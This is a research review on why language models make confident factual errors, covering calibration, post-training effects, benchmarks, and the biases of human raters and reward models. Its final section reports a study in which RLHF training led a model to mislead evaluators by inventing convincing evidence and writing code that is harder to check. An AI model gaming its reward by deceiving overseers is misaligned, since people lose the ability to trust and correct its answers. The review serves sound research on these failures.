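| Cost of an error | Town | Country | Continent | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.97 | Town |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.91 | Country |
| 10 | −4.0 | −0.2 | 0.67 | Continent |

When there is no penalty for errors, the model should name the town, even though it will be wrong 70% of the time. The country becomes the better answer once the penalty exceeds 0.5 points, and the continent once it exceeds about 6.8. Giving no answer is best only when the penalty exceeds about 32 points.

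These calculations work only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If it wrongly gave the town a probability of 0.8, its calculated average gain from naming the town would be 6 points with an error penalty of 10, but it would actually lose 4 points on average. An overconfident model will therefore be too specific even if it weighs the penalties correctly.

### Base models and unfamiliar names

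In August 2026, Srinivas and colleagues tested whether models fall back on generic claims when they don't recognise a name. They took 4,492 examples of eight kinds of fact from Wikidata, such as a person's birthplace, a company's headquarters and the network that first aired a programme. For each real subject, Google's Gemma 4 31B invented names with a similar background, such as Australian-sounding names in place of Peiper's. It also wrote ten generic endings for each sentence, such as "his hometown" or "a region in his country".

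The models came from the Pythia family of base models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their training text is public, so the researchers could check whether the invented names appeared in it. They took 1,000 names for each kind of fact, half of them real and half invented. Depending on the kind of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, and the median invented name appeared between zero and two times.

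A probe at the last token of the name could distinguish real subjects from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best just before the middle layers. These results agree with the familiarity signals in the previous section, though the probe may be partly detecting the style of the names Gemma invented. Spelling alone separated real names from invented ones fairly well in Brzezinka's study, and Srinivas and colleagues don't report how well spelling alone would work on their names.

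A second probe used the activations just before the model completed the sentence to predict whether the completion would be specific or generic. It did no better than chance in the early layers but was much more accurate in the later ones, especially in the 12-billion-parameter model. This result is less surprising than the first, because the later layers at that position are already computing the next word.

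The researchers used another model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, to judge how specific two Pythia models' completions were and whether each completion followed from the right answer. If the right answer was the Australian state of Victoria, "Australia" counted as true but less precise. Both Pythia models overwhelmingly gave specific completions, whether the subject was real or invented. These were often right for real subjects, but no town or company could be right for an invented one.

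A model might do this because its first word commits it to a name. The researchers therefore also compared ready-made endings by their *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives them. The smallest models assigned lower surprisal to correct generic endings than to wrong specific ones, but the larger models did the reverse. The preference for specific endings grew with model size and with the amount of context about the subject. The longer introductions for invented subjects borrowed much of their wording from those for real ones, so the larger models may have treated familiar detail as evidence.

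The models therefore had a signal that a name was unfamiliar but didn't use it to choose a safer ending, which supports the read-out explanation. The learning explanation also helps. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that larger models prefer specifics because most online text is specific. A biographer who doesn't know where someone was born will usually leave out the sentence, so "was born in" is rarely followed by anything vague in a base model's training data. Larger models may have learned this template better.

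Some of the generic endings were also poor alternatives. Few people would write that someone "was born in his hometown", which is true but gives almost no information. A model could assign this ending a low probability because it is odd English, and still write "England". The test therefore probably exaggerates the preference for unfounded detail somewhat.

The experiment also leaves open how current assistants behave. The Pythia models date from 2023, are small by today's standards and have had no post-training, so they were never trained to be cooperative speakers. The experiment is good evidence that learning to predict text doesn't by itself produce a Gricean retreat, but it doesn't show how well post-training could teach one. The judge was also less reliable on specificity, agreeing with human annotators on 87.4% of decisions, compared with 94.1% for truth.

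### Methods that trade detail for accuracy

Developers can also make a model's claims less specific from outside the model, based on how much its answers vary. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4o group the ones that meant the same thing. The first set contained only the most common answer. GPT-4o then built larger sets by adding the most similar answers, and for each set wrote a claim that covered its answers and excluded the rest.

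Similarity mattered more than popularity in this process, because neighbouring answers are easier to cover with one natural phrase. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" was 2020, the method would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 appeared in more samples. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the claims widened from Kyiv to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to such a center anywhere in Ukraine.

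The remaining choice is how wide the claim should be. The method sets a threshold λ, which is the share of sampled answers that a claim must cover, using a set of questions with known answers. It chooses λ so that

$$P(\text{error rate at } \lambda \leq \epsilon) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Here ε is the highest error rate the user will accept, and α is the chance that the guarantee fails. With ε = 0.6 and α = 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the error rate on similar questions is at most 60%. "Conformal" methods are statistical methods that use known examples in this way to obtain guarantees about new ones. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so any particular claim may still be wrong.

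Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that its designers chose because GPT-4 got them wrong. Accuracy rose as the claims became broader, and it stayed within the guaranteed range on questions held back for testing. The same happened on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, where the model was more accurate to begin with.

The paper also reports that the method made a small model more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%. This comparison favours the small model, because the researchers changed the grading instructions to accept answers less specific than the reference, such as the right country instead of the town. GPT-4o's score came from attempts to give the exact answer, so the small model's higher score doesn't show that it knows more.

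Simply asking Llama to be less specific worked badly. It tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", and its vagueness did not depend much on its uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning Llama on about 3,800 examples produced by their method. The fine-tuned model could rewrite claims in biographies, even though the examples included no biographies. The rewritten claims had more support in Wikipedia, and they became more general as the required confidence rose.

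One of its rewrites shows why such a system shouldn't be judged by accuracy alone. The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level. For a man named Miguel Díaz, it first said he was born on 8 May 1994, then gave only the year, and finally said he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". This claim is hard to prove wrong because it rules out almost nothing, and a reader learns less from it than from "I don't know".

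Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, try to prevent this by giving credit for detail as well as accuracy. Their system splits a draft answer into separate claims and writes a more general version of each. It keeps the original claim if the available evidence supports it well enough, uses the general version if only that has enough support, and deletes the claim if neither does.

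A supported claim earns 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its general form. A deleted claim earns nothing, and an unsupported claim in either form loses 1 point. If the general version is certain to be right, a specific claim is worth generalizing when it has less than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers chose the system's thresholds to maximize this score on separate examples, while limiting unsupported claims to about 10%.

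In the main test, GPT-5.4 answered 2,280 questions, and the system extracted 11,705 claims from the answers. "Detail kept" in the table is the average credit per original claim before any penalty for lack of support.

| Treatment of the draft | Claims left | Supported | Detail kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Keep or reject the whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
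| Keep or delete each claim | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Keep, generalize or delete, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Keep, generalize or delete, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

Rejecting whole answers was by far the worst option because it discarded many good claims along with the bad ones. Deleting individual claims achieved most of the possible improvement. The totals imply that the calibrated system kept about as many claims in their original form as the deletion system did, and added roughly 260 general ones, of which about 94% had support. Making claims more general therefore helped slightly in this test.

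The weight of 0.6 is arbitrary, but with the same choices, the calibrated system would still beat deletion if a general claim counted only a tenth as much as a specific one. The version with fixed thresholds was too cautious. It made roughly 2,100 claims more general and had the highest share of supported claims, but it scored barely better than the unedited draft.

Huang, Xu and colleagues warn that vagueness could make weak systems appear trustworthy, and recommend reporting accuracy together with the amount of detail kept. Their system edits overly specific answers and can check claims against evidence, which a model answering from memory can't do. Its results don't show that GPT-5.4 could have identified on its own which details to leave out.

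### Confident errors before and after post-training

A model that has to judge for itself needs a reliable sign of its own uncertainty, and post-training may damage one of the most convenient signs. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared five base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions. Each model answered 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA.

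Their measure of confidence, called *sequence probability* here, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its answer:

$$\bar{p} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T)^{1/T}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ that of the second, and so on. The researchers counted an error as confident if this number was at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show the share of each model's confident answers that were wrong.

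| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% | 23.5% |

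When the base models gave an answer at least 95% probability, they were wrong less than 5% of the time, as expected of a calibrated model. The post-trained models were wrong 10% to 26% of the time at that confidence level. They also gave about 1.7 to 3.6 times as many confident correct answers as the base models, but confident errors increased by a much larger factor. OpenAI's chart of GPT-4 suggested the same pattern, but this evidence is broader because it covers several model families and open-ended questions.

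The exact increases are less reliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Confident errors by Qwen3 8B rise from 50 to 1,768 (35-fold) in the main comparison, but from 92 to 924 (tenfold) elsewhere. The tables also differ on whether post-training lowered or raised the models' accuracy. All of them show a large increase in confident errors, so the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

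On PopQA, these errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. In Mistral's confident errors, the first token of the right answer had a median probability rank of 42 on PopQA but 6 on TriviaQA, which asks about better-known subjects. For obscure subjects, post-training seems to have made the model more confident in guesses based on little knowledge.

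Confident errors increased at each stage of post-training in Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The base model made 63, and the count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after preference training, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong also rose over the same stages, from 4% to 8%, then 12%, then 13%.

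Huang, Li and colleagues blame part of this on the mathematics of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers of which one is preferred. If Δ measures how much more the model has come to favour the preferred answer over the other since this training began, the penalty is

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}\right)$$

where β is a fixed positive number. The penalty is 0.127 when βΔ is 2 and 0.018 when it is 4, but it never reaches zero. Training can therefore always reduce it by widening the gap, even if the model has no knowledge that would justify choosing one answer over the other. They propose capping the gap, with a lower cap where the original model was less certain, and in a ten-round test on Mistral this reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO, though by only 2% after the first round.

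The argument can't explain the whole increase, since confident errors in Tülu 3 had already quadrupled before preference training began. Confident errors also occur without any post-training. Small models trained only on true biographies of invented people were confidently wrong about people who weren't in their training data. Post-training seems to make an existing problem much worse.

Some of the increase comes from the chat format in which people normally use these models. To measure this, the researchers also gave the post-trained models a question followed by "A:", without the usual chat markers.

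| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat format, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, so changes to the weights probably account for part of the increase. But only about half of the increase remained in Mistral, a third in Qwen3 and 15% in Llama, so these counts don't support the paper's claim that the weights account for most of it. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the prompt for the base models included an instruction and two worked examples that the bare question left out.

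Post-training did not seem to erase the internal difference between right and wrong answers. Huang, Li and colleagues trained probes to separate Mistral's confident correct answers from its confident errors. Near the last layer, the probes' AUROC was 0.81 before ten rounds of preference training and 0.80 afterwards. This supports the read-out explanation, since output confidence became less reliable while the internal signal stayed about the same. However, the signal may partly reflect how well known the subject was. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, how well known the subject was detected many errors almost as well as probes did.

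### Whether sequence probability is a fair measure

A fair measure of factual confidence should change only when a model becomes more or less sure of the fact, but sequence probability also depends on how the model words its answer. Suppose a model writes "Maren Oldquist was born in Kettering", with each word as one token, and gives 0.99 to each of the first five words and 0.8 to the town. The sequence probability, calculated as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, is 0.955. If the same model answers only "Kettering", again with probability 0.8, the sequence probability is 0.8. A confidence threshold between these two values would count only the full sentence as confident.

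The measure can also understate a model's confidence in a fact. A model might give the town a probability of 0.99 but each of the five words before it only 0.8, because the sentence could be phrased in several ways. Its length-normalized sequence probability would be 0.83, even though it is almost certain of the birthplace. In both cases, the score mixes certainty about wording with certainty about the fact.

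The choice of confidence threshold affected some of the results. When developers trained a Mistral model on example answers, it began to reply in full sentences, and its wrong answers averaged 12.5 tokens, compared with 3.2 for the base model. Confident errors fell by 93%, from 186 to 13, at a threshold of 0.95, but rose by 10%, from 1,341 to 1,473, at a threshold of 0.80.

Tülu 3 is a better test because its answers stayed at about three tokens throughout post-training, so length can't explain its increase. Huang, Li and colleagues also measured the *entropy* of each answer's first token, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options. In Tülu 3, this fell from 3.63 for the base model to 1.94 at the end of post-training. Form can still affect this measure, because an assistant that has learned to begin directly with a name will have fewer plausible first words than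 a base model, regardless of what it has learned about the answer.

Post-training also changes what the probabilities mean. A base model's probabilities estimate how often a piece of text would follow the question in its training data. After post-training, they also reflect which responses earned rewards or resembled good examples. A probability of 0.99 for "Norwich" then means that the model will almost always write "Norwich", not that Norwich has a 99% chance of being right. Users don't normally see these numbers, so confident errors on this measure can increase without the answers sounding more certain.

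Sequence probability is therefore a fair test of whether software can use output probabilities to filter out errors, but a poor measure of belief. Filtering by it still helps a little. Among confident answers, discarding the fifth with the lowest sequence probability raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for the post-trained Mistral model and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3 8B.

Asking the question again is not a reliable alternative. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to the questions that Mistral had got confidently wrong, about 68% of the errors persisted. Agreement between samples was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones in this group, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral. This is partly because the researchers selected high-confidence answers, and a model will usually repeat an answer it gives a probability of 0.95. But it is still a problem for methods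 that rely on varied answers. If all 100 samples give Norwich as Oldquist's birthplace, Jiang and colleagues' method has no other towns from which to build a broader claim.

### How often current assistants guess

Another approach is to ignore the probabilities and count how often an assistant answers when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced such a test for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test asks factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and lets models decline to answer. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for errors encourages models to attempt every question.

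The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus declined questions. It measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, so "guessing rate" is a better name. Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, the rate is not the chance that a given answer is false. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other 10. Its rate is 100%, although only a tenth of its answers are wrong. A second model gets 20 right and 20 wrong and declines the other 60. Its rate is only 25%, but half of its answers are wrong.

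The rate is imperfect even in that role. A lucky guess counts as a correct answer, and the calculation excludes correct answers. A partial answer counts in the denominator but not as an error, so a model might be able to lower its rate by being vague as well as by abstaining.

The leading models differ widely. The GPT-6.2 figures are from November 2026 and appear in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), while the others are from October.

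| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

A model with a high guessing rate can still know a lot. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had the highest accuracy in the October results, at 68%, and an overall score of 46. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is more than two-thirds of those it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that it took first place on the test, despite knowing fewer of the answers, because it made far fewer errors.

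Which of these models is more useful depends on how serious an error is, as with Oldquist's birthplace. The test's main score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one.

Google's earlier models were less cautious. About a year before Gemini 4, The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original version of the test. Two Gemini 2.5 models had the same rate, although Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable. But the rate covers only questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and models usually get easy questions right, so their removal probably explains little of the fall from 88% to 11%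 or less. For the same reason, learning more facts can't explain the fall either. The newer models must respond differently to questions they can't answer correctly, though the scores don't show which part of their training caused the change.

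## What human raters and reward models notice, and what they miss

Preference training could make an assistant guess more or less often, depending on what raters notice when they compare its answers. A rater can see within seconds that an answer is complete, well organised and confident. Checking whether Maren Oldquist was born in Norwich takes longer, and some raters won't do it.

### From pairs of answers to a reward

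Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. In the version that Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) give in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the reward model assigns each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a reward model scores two responses equally, it assigns each a 50% probability of being the one the rater prefers. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other gets 73%, and one that scores 2 points higher gets 88%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the response the rater chose and, like the loss for predicting text, has no term for truth.

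The following illustration uses invented numbers. A user asks where Oldquist was born. One answer says Norwich, which is specific but false, and the other says England, which is generic but correct. Raters who miss the error prefer the specific answer 80% of the time, because it seems more informative. Raters who catch the error prefer it 5% of the time. If d is the share of raters who catch the error, the specific answer wins with probability

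$$0.8(1 - d) + 0.05d = 0.8 - 0.75d$$

If 30% of raters catch the error (d = 0.3), the false answer wins 57.5% of comparisons. It stops winning a majority only when at least 40% of raters catch the error.

Training can turn a narrow majority into a strong tendency. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning from a reward model:

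$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π_old(y) and π_new(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. The table shows the results for a model that at first gives the two answers equally often, with β = 0.1.

| Raters who catch the error | Comparisons the false answer wins | Its reward minus the correct answer's | How often the trained model gives it |
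|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.5% | 0.97 | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 57.5% | 0.30 | 95% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 35% | −0.62 | 0.2% |

Real training usually stops well short of this ideal, so the last column exaggerates the effect. It still shows that the same procedure can nearly eliminate a false answer or make it the usual one, depending on how many raters notice the error.

The table also relies on the assumptions that the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly and that errors stay equally easy to catch. Either assumption can fail, because a reward model can give a feature more weight than the raters did, and a model in training can learn to make errors that are harder to spot. Evidence about raters, reward models and trained models therefore has to be weighed separately.

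### Crowdworkers and assertive answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what goes into a rater's overall score. They collected 4,440 annotations of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text had any of ten kinds of error. A separate group rated each text's quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

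The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less. Raters can notice a refusal without doing any research, and the crowdworkers agreed about refusals far more than about factual errors (0.94 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). Raters may have cared little about factual errors or failed to notice them, and this experiment can't show which.

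Some of the texts were answers to a different prompt, such as a summary of the wrong article. The crowdworkers were instructed to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms, so the mismatch should have made no difference, but they still marked these texts as less factual. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

In a second experiment, with 7,200 annotations of 1,500 texts, the researchers used hidden instructions to have the models write either authoritatively or cautiously. To estimate how many errors the crowdworkers missed, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary texts, although the researchers had found fewer. An assistant that admits uncertainty could therefore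 be rated lower for errors it didn't make.

Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68. This doesn't show that a confident tone raises scores, since better answers may sound more confident. The hidden instructions are better evidence, because cautious texts got the lowest quality ratings. But the instructions changed more than tone. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, and the models refused 24% of the time when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% normally. The researchers left refusals out of the main comparison of error rates, and they acknowledge that their own checks are an imperfect standard.

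### How carefully raters read

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of why raters miss errors. The study tracked annotators' mouse movements as they compared answers. They reread an answer in only about half of the trials and rarely went back to the prompt. They agreed more often when they had reread an answer, but less often when they had taken a long time, perhaps because those pairs were harder.

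Even people whose task is to find errors miss many of them. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), experts rechecked an existing collection of annotated summaries by reviewing possible errors that a language model suggested. They found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that the original annotators had labelled consistent with their source, and the total number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Annotators of summaries have a source text to compare with, unlike a rater judging a biography from memory.

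Raters are also inconsistent. In a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Random inconsistency like this pulls win rates towards 50% and shrinks the gaps between rewards, but it doesn't favour false answers over true ones. Raters can favour false answers when they respond consistently to a visible feature. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes that some annotators have no settled preference and form one on the spot from whatever features stand out. If confident wording stands out and a wrong birthplace doesn't, collecting more ratings will only strengthen the reward model's bias towards confident wording.

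### Experts, citations and hedges

Citations are a good test of whether raters reward accuracy or only its appearance, because a reader can see a citation without checking whether it supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) studied people's choices between answers from models that search the web. Citations that supported the claim made an answer more likely to win (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

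*SciArena* (2025) reports that researchers rating answers about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached to the claims. They also favoured longer answers less than the public did in Search Arena, with a length coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, in which all the raters had access to the cited sources. They estimated how an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead over the other answer on one feature grew by one standard deviation. Citing a wider range of sources raised that chance by 1.8 percentage points, but citing more overall lowered it by 3.5 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, answers were also less likely to win when their in-text citations didn't match the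 reference list.

These findings suggest that raters don't always reward whatever looks most thorough. They are limited evidence that experts check facts, since anyone can notice a missing list entry without opening a source. SciArena's finding about correctly attached citations is more relevant, but it doesn't separate the effect of expertise from that of the setting, because the researchers and the Search Arena users also asked different questions.

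Well-placed hedges can also help people decide which statements to accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) hedged all of an AI partner's wrong statements and none of its correct ones. People's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones hardly changed (79% to 74%, not statistically significant). When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 fell on correct statements, and the hedges had no significant effect on acceptance. The first condition needed someone who already knew the answers. Accepting a statement is also different from rating an answer, and a rater might still prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

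### AI judges in place of people

Developers often have another language model compare the answers, because human ratings are slow and expensive. AI judges can also give cautious answers lower scores. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored hedged and confident versions of answers to job interview questions. All seven scored the hedged versions lower on average, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. Part of the gap may reflect content as well as tone, because some hedged versions made weaker claims. For example, "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving" claims less than "My greatest strength is problem-solving".

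Sometimes people demand more detail than an AI judge does. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared human evaluators with an AI judge on answers to Korean legal questions and found that they agreed 88.3% of the time. In some disagreements, the judge passed a generic answer that lacked a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry, and the human evaluators marked it down. The judge also wrongly rejected some answers that gave more detail than a short official reference. The human evaluators had reference answers, so they were looking for correct details rather than just any details.

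AI judges choose the better answer much more often when they can look things up. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested them on pairs of long factual answers for which the better answer was already known. GPT-4o chose correctly between 63% and 78% of the time, depending on the prompt and other settings. Adding a fact-checking tool improved every judge tested, and the judges with tools chose the known better answer more often than human annotators did. In the Oldquist illustration, the tool raises d without changing the preference for detail.

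### What reward models pay for

A reward model can go wrong even if its raters don't, because it learns from their choices, which don't show what they were responding to. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models and AI judges with people. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time on average.

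On the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36). The training data may explain this difference. Annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers used it, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list. The answers with jargon may have been better in other ways, so these choices don't show that annotators liked the jargon itself. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs.

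The models and people disagreed about as often on vagueness, with the models favouring vague answers much more than people did. This complicates the Oldquist illustration, in which the specific answer has the advantage. The vague answers in the test made many broad claims, while the originals made a few precise ones, so the vague answers also covered more of the topic. An answer can look complete because it names a town or because it touches on every aspect of a topic, and the second approach carries less risk of stating something false.

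Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, provide more direct evidence about invented facts. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led a major benchmark at the time. Language models suggested features it might reward, then rewrote answers to add or remove each one. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward but made an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the answer.

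One group of prompts was about plausible events that never happened. Adding subtle false details to the answers raised the reward model's score by an average of 2.52 points, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. But the AI judge preferred the versions with invented details only 15.6% of the time. The same reward model also often gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between the words, which suggests that some of its preferences have little to do with what raters wanted.

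The test covers one reward model and one kind of question, and no human raters judged the pairs. People who didn't know that an event was fictitious might well have preferred the same answers as the reward model. The result shows that the model rewards made-up answers, but not whether it learned to do so from raters who believed them.

Reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. A good reward model should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

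Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's activations that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. After this, all five models tended to score the direct version higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and the hedged version higher where they could not. The models apparently contained some usable information about which questions they could not answer correctly, but their general bias against hedging had hidden it. This resembles the read-out explanation, except that the unused signal is in the reward model instead of the assistant.

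Some kinds of caution can raise an answer's score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identified six superficial features that raised the scores given by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. One was assertive wording, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect". Another was a precise-looking statement of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence", with nothing to support the figures. It seems a hedge that looks expert can raise the score, whether or not it is accurate. The list is based on only 50 pairs of answers and one reward model, so other reward models may differ.

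A reward model may also favour a false statement because the user believes it. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could judge correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models now favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

Strong style preferences are common, but their size is hard to measure. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on comparisons in which people had chosen the shorter, plainer answer. The models' rankings matched the human choices only 20% to 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These pairs are unusual by design, and some of the human choices are probably noise, so agreement would be higher on a random sample. Adjusting the final layer of each reward model raised agreement by an average of 18 percentage points, which suggests that much of the style bias can be separated from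 the rest of what the models have learned.

### Errors that become harder to catch

We can't tell from raters' mistakes or a reward model's biases what an assistant will learn. Crowdworkers had earlier approved of chatbots that copied ChatGPT's style without its accuracy, but those chatbots learned by imitation rather than from rewards. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained on rewards.

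In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage and earned more for correct decisions. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own tests.

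The researchers trained the reading model with two different rewards, one from earlier evaluations of similar arguments and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The programming reward was an automatic imitation of human checking that gave credit for passing the two easiest tests. The table shows the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

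| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

After the model was trained, the overall share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly rose. With the first reward used for the reading task, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Less effort doesn't explain the change, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training.

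The trained reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model's wrong programs passed the evaluators' own tests more often and were harder to read. In both tasks, training removed the flaws that people used as clues to deeper errors.

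If the first reading result applied to Oldquist's birthplace, the share of raters who catch the error would fall from 59% to 35%, below the 40% break-even point. A developer who collected new ratings after training would then reward an error that the first raters had marked down. The comparison is loose because the reading task tested the use of a passage, not recall of facts, and three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. With more time or better tools, evaluators might have caught more of the errors.

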